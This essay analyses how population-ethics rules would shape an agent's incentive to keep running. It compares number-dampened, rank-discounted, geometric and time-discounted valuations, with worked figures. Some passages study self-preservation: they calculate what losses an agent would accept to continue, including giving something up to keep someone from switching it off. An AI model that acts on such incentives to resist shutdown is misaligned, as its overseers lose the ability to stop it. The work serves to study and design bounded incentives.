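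There is a published result about populations that helps here. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider choices made against a *background population*, which consists of people who exist at the same level of well-being whatever we choose. They prove that if the background population is large enough, variable-value views agree with a rule that adds up the amounts by which each new life exceeds the background average. (Economists call a rule of this form *critical-level utilitarianism*, because it counts each life by how far it lies above or below a fixed level.)

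An agent's past is a background of this kind, since none of its choices can change it. So when an agent with a long past compares two short futures, it should add up how far each new step is above its past average. For example, after 1,000 steps at 10, ten steps at 12 exceed the past average by 20 in total, while a single step at 20 exceeds it by 10. The number-dampened rule ranks the ten steps higher, since the whole run is worth 100.20 with them and 100.10 with the single step. The tenth step at 12 also adds nearly as much as the first. When additional steps are better than the past and few compared with it, the rule comes close to plain adding, even though it is intended to make additional steps count for less.

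If the new steps are exactly as good as the past, the sum in Tarsney and Thomas's result is zero for a future of any length, so their theorem doesn't determine how the number-dampened rule ranks longer and shorter futures. The rule always ranks the longer one higher, because f still grows slightly. This growth is the gain of 100 × 0.9^n.

### When the future is slightly worse

Suppose instead that the agent has had ten steps at 10, and all its later steps would be worth 9.5, which is still very good. The agent should take all of them under summing, stop at once under averaging, and continue for a while before stopping under the number-dampened rule.

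With N steps in all, the mean is 9.5 + 5/N and the value of the run is

(1 − 0.9^N) × (95 + 50/N).

| Steps in all, N | Mean step value | Value of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 65.13 |
| 20 | 9.75 | 85.65 |
| 30 | 9.67 | 92.57 |
| 50 | 9.60 | 95.51 |
| 64 | 9.58 | 95.67 |
| 100 | 9.55 | 95.50 |
| 1,000 | 9.505 | 95.05 |

The value of the run peaks at step 64 and then falls slowly towards 95. On Hurka's graph, as Sider reads it, moving right adds more value than dropping to a lower curve removes, but only up to step 64. The sixty-fifth step is worth 9.5, just below the break-even value at which one more step would leave the value of the run unchanged.

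The agent would eventually want to stop however small the difference in quality was. The growth in f shrinks by a tenth with each step. The harm done by lowering the mean shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/N², so it eventually outweighs the growth in f. The agent does best to stop at step 85 if the later steps are worth 9.9, and at step 53 if they are worth 9. Making the shortfall ten times as large therefore moves the stopping point only 32 steps earlier.

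An agent that works this out at step 10 has no reason to change its mind at step 64. Under the rule, it compares whole runs, counting every step from the start no matter when it makes the comparison.

But the preference for stopping is very weak. If an agent at step 64 ran on forever, its run would be worth 95 instead of 95.67, a loss of 0.7 per cent. Almost any advantage in continuing would outweigh this. For instance, if the agent expected later steps to improve from 9.5 to 9.6, an endless run would be worth 96, and it would no longer want to stop at step 64. An agent that is slightly uncertain about the quality of its future might therefore be right to continue, even if its best estimate is that its future will be somewhat worse than its past.

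### What the agent would pay to continue

So far, the agent could lose by continuing only through lower quality. Suppose now that it can continue only by accepting a one-off loss of d, so that every step is worth 10 except one of the remaining steps, which is worth 10 − d. The loss might be a setback to its task, or whatever it gives up to keep somebody from switching it off.

If the agent has had n steps and stops, its run is worth 10 × f(n). If it continues until it has had N steps, its step values add up to 10N − d, the mean is 10 − d/N, and the run is worth f(N) × (10 − d/N). Continuing is better as long as

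d < 10N × (1 − f(n)/f(N)).

After 50 steps, the expression in brackets is about 0.00515 for any large N. The agent will therefore accept a loss of up to about 54 for 1,000 more steps. For a million more steps, it will accept a loss of up to about 51,500, although its first 50 steps were worth only 500 in total. If the future is endless, the agent will accept any finite loss to keep running.

Running on for ever adds only 0.5 to the value of this agent's run, yet it can be worth a loss of 51,500 because the two numbers are in different units. The loss is measured in step value, and one unit of step value changes the value of the run by f(N)/N, the weight given to each step. This is about 10/N when N is large, so a loss of 54 over 1,050 steps lowers the value of the run by about 0.5, and so does a loss of 51,500 over a million steps. The gain from continuing is nearly fixed, but a longer run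 spreads the loss over more steps, so the agent can accept a larger total loss.

The limit is thus on how far the *mean* can fall. After 50 steps, the agent will accept a fall of at most about 0.05. It would refuse an endless future in which every step was worth 9.94, because the mean would approach 9.94. But it would accept a million further steps if one was worth −51,000 and the others were each worth 10. Most people would probably think these priorities are backwards.

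A summing agent would give up even more, as much as 10 for each additional step, or 10 million for a million steps. After 50 steps, the number-dampened agent's limit is about half a per cent of that. But its limit grows with the length of the future in nearly the same way, so dampening lowers the limit without capping it. An averaging agent would give up nothing, because steps at 10 can't raise a mean of 10.

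Tarsney and Thomas find a similar pattern when they ask how large a sacrifice average utilitarianism would justify to prevent a human catastrophe. In their example, ten billion people are alive now and will live at welfare level 1.5 if the catastrophe happens. If humanity survives, 10^17 more people will live at level 2, which represents a very good but normal human life. If we ignore all other creatures, past and present, average utilitarianism would justify a total loss to the present generation of up to 5 × 10^16, or five million units per person, to prevent the catastrophe. The losses are so large because the people who bear them would be a tiny part of the resulting population.

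In that example, the future is better than the present, so even an averaging agent has a reason to keep running. The same effect increases the loss an agent will accept in our case. If a variable-value agent has had 50 steps at 10 and could have 1,000 more at 12, it will accept a one-off loss of up to 2,054 to get them. An averaging agent would accept up to 2,000, or 2 for each new step, and the remaining 54 comes from the growth in f.

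Tarsney and Thomas also reverse the question. They suppose the present generation will live at level 1 if humanity survives, and ask how large a gain to these people would be worth giving up to prevent the catastrophe. The answer is only about 10^10 units in total, or one per person, and it hardly increases with a larger future population. If the catastrophe happens, there are no future people to dilute a gain to the present generation.

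One measure of the gain from running longer is how much we would have to add to the value of one step to make the agent prefer stopping now to running forever. After 50 steps worth 10 each, adding 2.6 is enough. If stopping there raised the last step's value from 10 to 12.6, the 50 steps would have a mean of 10.052 and the run would be worth just over 100, which is more than an endless run at 10 can reach. The same agent would give up 51,500 in total step value to run for another million steps.

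| Steps so far | Gain from running on for ever | Largest one-off loss for 1,000 more steps | Largest one-off loss for a million more steps | One-off gain that makes stopping as good as running on for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9 | 3,520 | 3.49 million | 53.5 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 1,240 | 1.22 million | 27.7 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 54 | 51,500 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.29 | 266 | 0.03 |

Every figure in the table falls as the agent gets older, so an agent with a fixed maximum length will eventually accept almost no loss to continue. After 200 steps, it would accept a loss of only 0.007 for a million more steps. But without a maximum length, a long enough future can justify any given loss. After 200 steps, the agent would accept a loss of 100 for about 14 billion more steps.

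### Two senses of a bounded incentive

People who hope that a variable-value view will limit an agent's reason to continue might mean that it limits how much continuing can add to the *value of the run*. The incentive is bounded in this sense if there is also a limit on how good a step can be. If no step can be worth more than 12, no run can be worth more than 120. The dampening function doesn't supply that limit, because it only limits the effect of the number of steps. An endless future at 1,000 per step would bring the value of the run to 10,000.

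Spears and Stefánsson mention that supporters of variable-value views could respond to their argument with a similar limit for populations, capping how much one person's well-being can contribute to the value of the world. But some enormous benefits to people who are already very well off would then count for nothing, as Spears and Stefánsson point out. Such a cap on the steps of a run would also make the agent indifferent to further improvements in its best steps. This may be easier to accept if a step's value measures progress on a task that can be finished.

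A bound on the value of the run matters most when the agent takes risks. Ng (1991), in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, asks how humanity should treat measures such as nuclear power that may affect its chances of survival. He defines extreme caution as refusing to do anything that may lower those chances, and argues that whether we should be extremely cautious depends on whether our expected welfare is infinite or finite. Expected welfare is infinite for an agent that sums an endless series of good steps, but finite for a number-dampened agent even if it could run forever, so the number-dampened agent can accept some risk of being stopped in exchange for higher quality.

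Suppose the agent has had 50 steps at 10 and can try to raise all its later steps from 10 to 10.1, but the attempt might end its run at once. The run is worth 101 if the attempt succeeds, 99.5 if it fails, and 100 if the agent doesn't try. If the agent maximises expected value, it will accept a risk of up to 66 per cent. A summing agent with a million steps ahead of it would accept a risk of just under 1 per cent for the same improvement.

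The other thing people might mean by a bounded incentive is a limit on how much *step value* the agent would sacrifice in order to continue. There is no such limit under a number-dampened rule if the future can be arbitrarily long. (Exponential discounting, which weights each step by its date, does set one, because the weight of the step that bears the loss does not shrink as the run gets longer.)

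Stipulating that no single step can be worse than −10 would not help much. One step could then lose at most 20, but the rule depends only on the mean, so the agent could spread a larger loss over many steps. After 50 steps at 10, it would accept a future of a million steps with more than 2,500 at −10, if the rest were worth 10. It would accept these bad steps, over fifty times as many as the good steps it had already had, even though continuing could add almost nothing to the value of its run.

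## Can the gain be limited without the rule turning into averaging?

With k = 0.9, an agent that has had fifty good steps gains almost nothing by continuing, but its run also gets worse if it continues with steps only slightly below its past standard. A k closer to 1 lets more steps count as improvements, but it also lets the agent gain far more by continuing. Another dampening function might keep the gain small without making the agent so selective. To find out, we need to know which steps count as improvements under a given function.

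### The break-even value of one more step

Suppose a run has n steps with a positive mean of m, so that its value is f(n) × m. One more step worth x changes the mean to (nm + x)/(n + 1), and the value of the run becomes

f(n + 1) × (nm + x)/(n + 1).

The break-even value is the x that makes this equal to f(n) × m. Solving for x gives

x = m × [(n + 1) × f(n)/f(n + 1) − n].

If we write f(n) as f(n + 1) minus the last increase in f, this simplifies to

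x = m × (1 − E), where E = (n + 1) × (f(n + 1) − f(n))/f(n + 1).

Economists call a quantity like E an *elasticity*. E is the percentage growth in f divided by the percentage growth in the number of steps, with both percentages measured against the longer run. If one more step lengthens the run by 1 per cent and raises f by 0.3 per cent, then E is 0.3, and the step has to be worth at least 70 per cent of the mean.

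With summing, f(n) = n, so E is 1, the break-even value is zero, and any step with a positive value is an improvement. With averaging, f is constant, so E is 0 and the break-even value is m.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, give the same formula for populations in a slightly different form and call x the *critical level*. In their example, f is 1 for one person, 2 for two, 2.6 for three, and 3 for any larger number. The critical level is zero for one person, 31 per cent of the mean for two, 47 per cent for three, and equal to the mean for four or more.

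With k = 0.9, another year at 900 improves the life of Hurka's man after 33 years at 1,000 but not after 34, because the formula gives a break-even value of about 892 after 33 years and just over 900 after 34.

If f is *concave*, meaning that each step adds no more to f than the one before, E lies between 0 and 1 and the break-even value lies between zero and the mean. This agrees with Tarsney and Thomas's result that if the total view and the average view both prefer one population to another, so does every rule of the form f(n) × m with a bounded and concave f. A step above the mean raises both the sum and the mean of a run, so it improves the run under any concave f. A step below zero lowers both. The choice of f matters only for steps that are good but below the run's mean.

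### Why a bounded gain leads to averaging

When all steps are equally good, the gain from extending the run has a limit only if f is bounded. The following argument proves that if f is also concave, E must shrink to zero as the run gets longer.

1. Since f never falls and never exceeds its bound, it approaches some ceiling, F.
2. In a run of N steps, each step in the second half adds at least as much to f as the last one does. The second half therefore adds at least N/2 times the last increase.
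3. The second half adds f(N) − f(N/2) in total. Both of these approach F as N grows, so the difference between them approaches zero.
4. N times the last increase must therefore approach zero too. Dividing it by f(N), which is close to F, gives E, so E also approaches zero.

The break-even value therefore approaches m, so once a run is long enough, an agent judges the next step almost exactly as an averaging agent would.

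Without concavity, f could grow in occasional jumps, and E would be large at each jump. But E still couldn't stay above any fixed positive number. If E never fell below 0.1, for example, the jth step would multiply f by at least 1 + 0.1/j. The product of these factors grows without limit because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, so f would have no ceiling.

Blackorby and colleagues report two related theorems about populations. If the critical level is a constant fraction of the mean, strictly between zero and one, the Repugnant Conclusion follows. If the fraction may vary but never decreases as the population grows, the rule can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by approaching the average view.

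A rule can avoid turning into averaging if f is allowed to grow without bound. If f(n) = n^p, with p between 0 and 1, the break-even value stays close to (1 − p) × m however long the run gets. With p = 1/2, which makes f the square root of n, an agent that has had a million steps worth 10 each would still gain from a step worth 5.01. But the gain from continuing then has no limit. A run of steps worth 10 each is worth 100 after 100 steps and 10,000 after a million.

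The gain is still unlimited if f(n) is the natural logarithm of 1 + n, which grows much more slowly. A run at 10 is then worth about 46 after 100 steps and only 138 after a million, but each doubling of a long run adds about another 7, so there is no ceiling. E is roughly 1 divided by the logarithm of n, so it shrinks to zero as well, and the rule slowly approaches averaging.

| Dampening function | Break-even value after 10 steps, as a share of the mean | After 100 steps | After a million steps | Is the gain at constant quality limited? |
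|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summing | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Square root | 49% | 50% | 50% | No |
| Logarithm | 61% | 78% | 93% | No |
| Geometric, k = 0.99 | 5% | 42% | 100% | Yes |
| Geometric, k = 0.9 | 44% | 99.97% | 100% | Yes |
| Averaging | 100% | 100% | 100% | There is no gain |

### What happens before the limit

Since no agent runs forever, the results for run lengths an agent might reach could matter more than the limit. For the geometric function, let a = n × (1 − k), which is the length of a run divided by the ceiling of f, 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.9, the ceiling is 10, so a is 1 after ten steps and 5 after fifty. With k = 0.999999, a reaches 1 only after a million steps.

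When k is close to 1, E is approximately a/(e^a − 1), and a fraction of approximately e^(−a) of the original gain remains. The original gain is what a new agent would get from running forever at constant quality.

| a | Break-even value as a share of the mean | Share of the original gain left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 61% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 2 | 69% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 5% |
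| 5 | 97% | 0.7% |

These percentages depend on k only through a, so changing k changes how many steps it takes to reach a given row, but not the values in it. A designer who wants 95 per cent of the gain to be gone after 1,000 steps can choose k = 0.997, but the break-even value at that point will then be about 84 per cent of the mean.

Other bounded functions give different results. With f(n) = n/(n + c), where c is any positive constant, the percentage of the gain left and the break-even value as a percentage of the mean always add up to 100. So when 5 per cent of the gain is left, the break-even value is already 95 per cent of the mean. That is worse than the geometric function if we want the agent to keep accepting good steps.

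A function that sums the first 1,000 steps and then stops growing seems to do much better, but only up to that point. After 950 steps, only 5 per cent of the gain is left and the break-even value is still zero. At 1,000 steps, the break-even value jumps to the full mean.

The trade-off remains over longer stretches of a run with any bounded function. Suppose a share R of the original gain is left, so f has reached 1 − R of its ceiling. f can then grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − R), so the value of the run must fall if the mean falls by more than the share R. If the agent doubles the length of its run, the new steps must therefore average at least 1 − 2R of the old mean, or the run loses value. That minimum is 90 per cent of the old mean with 5 per cent of the gain left, and 98 per cent with 1 per cent left. The agent with the 1,000-step function might accept one worthless step after 950,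 but it would still refuse to double its run with steps at 85 per cent of its mean.

### Spears and Stefánsson's calibration

The trade-off matters only if it is a mistake for an agent or a theory to reject good additions because they are below average. Spears and Stefánsson argue that it is a mistake, at least for populations, and that anyone who agrees must accept a rule much closer to the total view than variable-value theorists had in mind.

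Their test case is a happy professor in a developed country today. They expect each reader to be confident that the world would not be better if a life like the professor's, or the reader's own, had never existed and nobody else were affected. They then ask readers to keep this judgement while supposing that humanity's future is vast and splendid, so that the professor is one of more than a trillion people, most of whom are much better off. The argument depends only on the conditional judgement that the professor's life would still not make the world worse if the future were like this, and they don't claim to know that it will be.

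The professor pulls down the average, and in such a large population a strongly dampened rule is almost the average view. For the extra life not to make things worse, f must still be growing appreciably at a trillion people. In the example described earlier, the average is about 9.03 and the new life is at level 2, so the break-even value can be at most 22 per cent of the average. By the formula above, the constant α in Spears and Stefánsson's dampening function must then be at least about 2.33 trillion, which is within 1 per cent of the 2.35 trillion they report. The corresponding value of a is about 0.48, so after more than a trillion lives the rule still has over 60 per cent of its original gain to come.

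They also calibrate the rank-discounted rule, which Asheim and Zuber (2014) proposed in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*. Under this rule, the worst-off person's well-being gets a weight of β, the next person's gets β², and so on, with β between 0 and 1. Adding a person at level 2 moves each of the trillion people at level 10 up one place, which lowers all their weights slightly. The new life makes up for this only if β is at least 0.999999999999777.

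In the choice between ten billion excellent lives and a larger number of lives one hundredth as good, the calibrated number-dampened rule requires about 30 per cent more of the worse lives than the total view, and the calibrated rank-discounted rule requires only 13 per cent more. They argue that anyone who finds the total view repugnant here should find the two calibrated rules repugnant as well.

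Spears and Stefánsson compare their argument to one about risk by the economist Matthew Rabin. Rabin showed that if someone who maximises expected utility always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning *any* amount of money. The utility of money has to flatten very quickly to explain the first refusal, and the same curve becomes absurdly flat at larger sums. In population ethics, Spears and Stefánsson start from a small addition that should be acceptable. Accepting it means f can't flatten quickly, so they conclude that f can't be flat enough to rule out the large populations either. A variable-value view then either comes surprisingly close to the total view or counts surprisingly strongly against adding happy people.

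An earlier draft, *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (Spears and Stefánsson 2021), used the power function n^p instead. If there will be two trillion people and their average well-being is three times the professor's, p has to be at least 0.67, and if it is five times, at least 0.80. Both figures follow from the break-even value, (1 − p) × m, which is one third of the mean when p = 2/3 and one fifth when p = 4/5. But the power function is unbounded, so it implies the Repugnant Conclusion whatever p is. The later paper's function is a fairer test of a view that is supposed to avoid that conclusion.

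The draft also has an argument that covers every positive, increasing and concave f. If adding a life at level 1 doesn't worsen a population of ten trillion with an average of 10, f must have at least a certain slope at ten trillion, and by concavity it must be at least that steep at every smaller size. This limits how large f can be at ten billion. Spears and Stefánsson conclude that ten trillion lives at any positive level are better than ten billion lives ten times as good. The bound gives a slightly smaller multiple, about 9.9. If the average is 100, they state a multiple of 100 and the bound gives about 91, but this hardly weakens the argument.

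### How much the calibration proves

Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge several ways to resist their argument. One could deny that a professor's life is well worth living, though they hope most readers will not. One could cap the value of a single person's well-being, with the drawback already mentioned. A defender could also reply that the Repugnant Conclusion concerns *every* population of excellent lives, whereas the calibrated rules prefer the worse lives only in some cases. Spears and Stefánsson answer that what people find repugnant is the individual choice, so a theory that recommends many such choices gains little by avoiding the universal claim. They themselves don't think that the Repugnant Conclusion must be avoided, and suggest that it may be time to learn to live with it. (They set aside Sider's geometrism because it violates Non-Antiegalitarianism.)

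Their choice of lives one hundredth as good makes the calibrated rule look closer to the total view than worse lives would. If the lives are one two-hundredth as good, the total view requires two trillion of them to outweigh the ten billion excellent ones, and the number-dampened rule with α at 2.35 trillion requires about 4.5 trillion. If they are one three-hundredth as good, no number is enough, because ten billion people already bring f to 0.43 per cent of its ceiling. Somebody who thinks a life barely worth living is a thousandth as good as an excellent one could accept the happy-professor test and still avoid the repugnant conclusion in Parfit's original comparison. But they would not avoid it for much smaller populations of excellent lives, since a hundred million such people bring f to only about 0.004 per cent of its ceiling.

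The test is less compelling for the steps of a run. Nobody wants to say that a happy person's existence is regrettable because others are happier, and part of the reason is that the person has a life of their own, which a mediocre step does not. For achievements in particular, Hurka reports that many people think a career is better if it ends near its peak. Still, it would be odd if an agent that had worked extremely well for a million steps made its run worse by working at nine tenths of its usual standard for one more.

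Suppose a step at 90 per cent of the mean must still be worth taking after a million steps. E must be at least 0.1 at that point, which limits a to about 3.6 for the geometric function. The ceiling must therefore be at least 277,000 times the value that the first step of a run adds, compared with ten times when k = 0.9.

An agent with this larger ceiling behaves much like a summing agent for a long time. After 10,000 steps, its run is worth 98 per cent of the plain sum, and adding a step at 2 per cent of the mean quality so far still counts as an improvement. After a million steps, the gain from another step has fallen to 2.7 per cent of its original size, but an endless future of the same quality would still add about 7,400 steps' worth of value. Even if we required only that a step at 99 per cent of the mean be worth taking after a million steps, the ceiling would have to be about 154,000.

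### What a designer can choose

These ceilings are large partly because the geometric function has to stay close to summing for a very long time to still be growing noticeably after a million steps. Another function can pass the 90 per cent test with a much lower ceiling. Suppose f sums the first ten steps, then grows in proportion to n^0.1 until just past the millionth step, and then stays constant. This function is concave, and its break-even value stays at about 90 per cent of the mean between the tenth step and the millionth, but its ceiling is only about 32 steps' worth of value.

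The ceiling can be low because f has to grow very little to keep the break-even value at 90 per cent of the mean. To hold E at p, f has to grow by a factor of about 10^p each time the run becomes ten times as long. For a break-even value of 90 per cent, p is 0.1 and the factor is 1.26, so f grows from 10 to about 32 as the run lengthens from ten steps to a million. Over the same range, holding the break-even value at 50 per cent requires a ceiling of about 3,200, and holding it at the 22 per cent of the happy-professor case requires one of about 80,000.

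So the gain can have a limit while the rule keeps a fixed distance from averaging, but only up to some chosen length. Tarsney and Thomas make a similar point about populations. They can say how large a background population has to be before the average view agrees with a critical-level rule about a given choice, but they can't give a general figure for variable-value views, because such a view can stay arbitrarily close to the total view up to any given size. A designer can decide when the rule changes to averaging and how abruptly, but can't prevent the change if the gain is to be bounded. In our example, the low ceiling also makes the agent very selective from the eleventh step onward.

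Choosing the length is awkward if the rule is supposed to describe what is valuable. Blackorby and colleagues object that a rule that changes from summing to averaging gives moral significance to particular numbers of people. They doubt that anyone could choose those numbers without considering how many people the solar system or the universe can support, which would confuse what is valuable with what is possible. They prefer critical-level utilitarianism with a positive level. Applied to steps, this would keep the break-even value the same at every length, but the gain from continuing would have no limit as long as the steps stayed above that level.

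Their objection has less force against somebody choosing an incentive for an agent with a particular job. If the job should take about a thousand steps, there is a practical reason for f to level off somewhat later than that, even if a thousand has no moral importance. But if the job turns out to need ten times as many steps, the agent may reach the flat part of f before it has finished, and from then on any step below its average so far will make its run worse.

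## Do rules that weight steps by rank or by date do better?

Under a bounded rule of the form f(n) × m, an agent eventually refuses good steps because they fall below its average. Other rules limit the gain from continuing without using an average. They add up the values of the steps after weighting the first by 1, the next by k, the next by k² and so on, where k is between 0 and 1. The step that gets weight 1 is the best one in Sider's geometrism, the worst in Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounted rule, and the earliest in exponential discounting.

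If every step is worth 10, the order of the steps doesn't matter, and each of these rules values a run of n steps at 10 × (1 + k + … + k^(n−1)), as Ng's geometric rule does. With k = 0.9, no such run can be worth more than 100. The rules can give different values when some steps are worth more than others. Five steps worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have a value of 24.6 under the number-dampened rule, 26.3 under geometrism and 22.9 under the rank-discounted rule. Under exponential discounting, they are worth 22.9 if the run improves from 2 to 10 and 26.3 if it declines from 10 to 2.

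### Best steps first

Sider ranks the steps worth zero or more from the best down. If their values in that order are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, together they contribute

u₁ + k × u₂ + k² × u₃ + … + k^(n−1) × uₙ.

Bad steps have a separate ranking from the worst up, with the same weights, and the value of the run is the sum of the two parts. (Sider divides by powers of a number r greater than 1, so k here is 1/r. He thinks the most plausible versions have r close to 1.)

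Adding a good step moves every worse step down one rank and lowers its weight, but Sider proves that this loss never outweighs the new step's contribution. For example, if a run has steps worth 10, 8 and 3 and the agent adds one worth 5, the new step ranks third and the step worth 3 drops to fourth.

1. The steps worth 10 and 8 keep their places.
2. The new step takes third place, which now holds 5 instead of 3.
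3. The step worth 3 moves into fourth place, which was empty.

The weights are attached to places in the ranking, and every place now holds at least as much value as before, so the value of the run rises from 19.6 to 23.4. The same is true of any run, because each displaced step moves into a place that used to hold a step no better than itself. A new step worth x adds the least when it ranks last, where it adds x × k^n to a run with n good steps.

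Under geometrism, extra steps at constant quality can add only a limited amount of value in total, but every good step adds some. An agent with ten steps at 10 and an endless future at 9.5 stops at step 64 under the number-dampened rule. Under geometrism it never wants to stop, and the value of its run approaches 98.3. A step worth 1 after fifty steps at 10 still adds 0.005.

But age does little to weaken an agent's incentive if the agent expects to do better than ever before. A new best step gets the full weight and pushes every earlier step down one place, which cuts their combined value by a tenth. After fifty steps at 10, a step at 12 adds 12 − 9.95, or 2.05. After a million steps at 10, it still adds 2, compared with 0.00002 under the number-dampened rule. Thirty such steps would give the old agent 19 of the 20 units that an endless future at 12 could add.

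The rule also favours concentrating value in a few steps. A step at 10 and a step at 0 are worth 10 together, while two steps at 5 are worth 5 + 4.5, or 9.5. The effect grows with the length of the run. If an agent plans fifty steps at 10, the last-ranked step has a weight of about 0.006, so the agent can improve the plan by reducing that step to 0 to make one other step 0.06 better.

Sider constructed geometrism as a counterexample to Hudson's claim that every compromise between totals and averages must sometimes count adding happy people as making the world worse, but he does not endorse it. One of his two reasons is that it has "rather extreme results with respect to distributive justice". For example, it ranks one person at 10 and another at 0 above two people at 5 each.

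This reason has less force for a single run, since nobody suffers an injustice when an agent neglects one step for the sake of another. For achievements, the preference for peaks may be attractive. Many people would think more highly of a career with one masterpiece and several empty years than of a steadily mediocre one. For pleasure, it is hard to see why a gain of 0.06 units at one time should be worth giving up ten units at another.

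Sider's other reason, a variant of Hudson's objection to averaging, is that the relative weights of two new lives depend on how well off long-dead people were. The same problem arises for steps. Suppose an agent can have either two steps at 5.2 or one at 8 and one at 2. With no past, it should choose the two at 5.2, which are worth 9.88 instead of 9.80. After twenty steps at 4, it should choose the 8 and the 2, which makes the whole run worth 39.8 instead of 38.3. The number-dampened rule favours the two steps at 5.2 in both cases because it ranks runs of equal length by their totals.

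Different weights would not remove the preference for concentration. Pivato (2018), in *Rank-additive population axiology*, studies a large family of rules, including geometrism, that can use a different function at each place in the ranking to turn well-being into value. He shows that no rule in the family can both avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and be averse to inequality. Limiting the total value of many barely good lives requires the contribution of each such life to shrink towards zero as we move down the ranking from the best-off, whereas a rule that favours equality can never let that contribution shrink.

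Pivato's solution is to require aversion to inequality only above some low threshold. In his example the threshold is 1, and a life at level 2 contributes at least 0.69 however many others there are. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because doing so requires a ceiling only on the combined value of lives barely worth living. But if we apply the same functions to steps, the value of a run at level 2 grows without limit as steps are added. No rule of this kind can limit the gain from a long run of excellent steps, because they are above its threshold.

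### Worst steps first

Asheim and Zuber reverse the ranking. In the simplest version of their rule, if x₁ is the value of the worst step, x₂ that of the next worst and so on, the run is worth

x₁ + k × x₂ + k² × x₃ + … + k^(n−1) × xₙ.

Asheim and Zuber start the weights at k, while Bossert and colleagues start them at 1, as here. The resulting values differ only by a constant factor, so the rankings are the same. The full version also allows a critical level above zero and a function that transforms well-being before the rule weights it.

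The rule comes from a problem about generations. Suppose all generations are equally well off, and the present one can make a sacrifice that would slightly benefit every later one. The sacrifice is right if we add up well-being and there are enough later generations, but it is never right if the worst-off have absolute priority. Rank-discounting falls between these views: with k = 0.9, the present generation should sacrifice up to 9 units to provide one unit to each of infinitely many later generations. Asheim and Zuber (2022), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, present this kind of rule as a way to avoid both a dictatorship of the single worst-off person and a dictatorship of the many who are better off.

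The weights fall by a constant factor because of one of the axioms from which Asheim and Zuber derive the rule. Suppose two populations of the same size each gain one person, who has the same level in both and is the worst-off in both. The axiom requires the ranking of the two populations to stay the same. The newcomer moves everybody else up one place, and this preserves all such rankings only if it multiplies everybody else's weight by the same factor.

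Like the number-dampened rule, this one can treat adding a step of positive value as a loss. Two steps at 10 are worth 10 + 9, or 19. Adding a step worth 1 lowers the total to 1 + 9 + 8.1, or 18.1, because the new step takes the full weight and the weight on each of the other two falls by a tenth.

If an agent has had n steps at m, a new step worth x, with x no greater than m, changes the value of the run from m × f(n) to x + k × m × f(n), where f is Ng's geometric function. These are equal when

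x = m × (1 − k) × f(n) = m × (1 − k^n).

With k = 0.9, the break-even value under the rank-discounted rule is 19 per cent of m after two steps, 65 per cent after ten and 99.5 per cent after fifty. Under the number-dampened rule with the same k, it is only 44 per cent after ten steps. So under the rank-discounted rule, too, steps below the agent's past standard eventually stop being worth adding, and this happens sooner.

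This rule limits the reason to continue more strictly than any rule so far. After fifty steps at 10, an endless future at 12 adds only 0.6 to the value of the run, compared with 20.5 under both the number-dampened rule and geometrism. The gain is small because the rule ranks better steps last, so the future steps come after the fifty the agent has already had. After n steps at 10, running forever with every future step worth q, where q is at least 10, adds 10 × q × 0.9^n. This amount shrinks by a tenth with every past step, no matter how large q is.

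A one-off loss, by contrast, counts in full if it makes that step the worst in the run. The agent with fifty steps at 10 will therefore accept a one-off loss of at most about 0.5 to gain an endless future at 10, whereas the number-dampened rule sets no such limit.

The emphasis on the worst steps causes trouble in long runs. Asheim and Zuber prove that if we replicate two populations enough times, the rule ranks them by their worst-off members and uses better-off ones only to break ties. Suppose one step in every hundred of an agent's run is worth 2 and the rest are worth 10. The run is worth 92 after a hundred steps, 48 after a thousand and 20 after ten thousand. It loses more than three quarters of its value between the hundredth step and the ten-thousandth, even though the agent works to the same high standard throughout and never has a bad step.

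Pivato describes a similar problem for populations. In his example, ten billion people have lives at level 100, fifty have lives at level 99, and an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth. Some people can be evacuated to a lunar colony, which will grow into a civilisation of a trillion people with lives at level one million. Alternatively, the same resources can be used to raise the fifty to level 100, perhaps by minor cosmetic surgery. If the weights fall quickly enough, the rule ranks the surgery above the evacuation.

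The example depends on the size of k. With the k of 0.999999999999777 that the happy-professor test requires, the weights have hardly fallen after ten billion people, so the rule easily favours the civilisation. It would take about 170 trillion people at level 100 for the rule to favour the surgery. With k = 0.9, however, a hundred steps are enough to produce the same result in a run. If an agent plans one step at 9 and ninety-nine at 10, the rule ranks raising the 9 to a 10 above adding an endless future at 3,000.

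### Earliest steps first

Exponential discounting weights steps by date. The formula is again x₁ + k × x₂ + k² × x₃, and so on, but x₁ is now the value of the earliest step and x₂ that of the next. Economists widely use exponential discounting to compare policies with far-future effects, and it is the usual way to add up rewards in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards.

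Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, report that the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey thought discounting was ethically indefensible and said it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". They also report that the economist James Mirrlees found that, without discounting, present generations should save up to half their net income for later ones. Zuber and Asheim propose discounting generations by rank, from worst-off to best-off, instead of by date. If each generation is at least as well off as the one before, this makes no difference, because the earliest generations are also the worst-off. If climate change makes later generations poorer, rank-discounting gives them more weight, while ordinary discounting still gives them less.

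For an agent deciding whether to continue, date and rank have very different effects. After n steps, the value of the whole run under exponential discounting is

value of the past + k^n × value of the future, counted from now.

The past is the same whatever the agent does, and the factor k^n applies to every future it could choose, so neither can affect its choice. An agent with an endless future at 10 compares 100 with nothing, whether it is at step 1 or step 1,000. Measured from the start of the run, the gain shrinks to 0.5 after fifty steps, as it does under Ng's rule, but anything the agent might lose by continuing shrinks by the same factor. Putting the same first step in front of two futures therefore never changes which is better. The economist Tjalling Koopmans made this feature, *stationarity*, one of the postulates from which he derived discounting.

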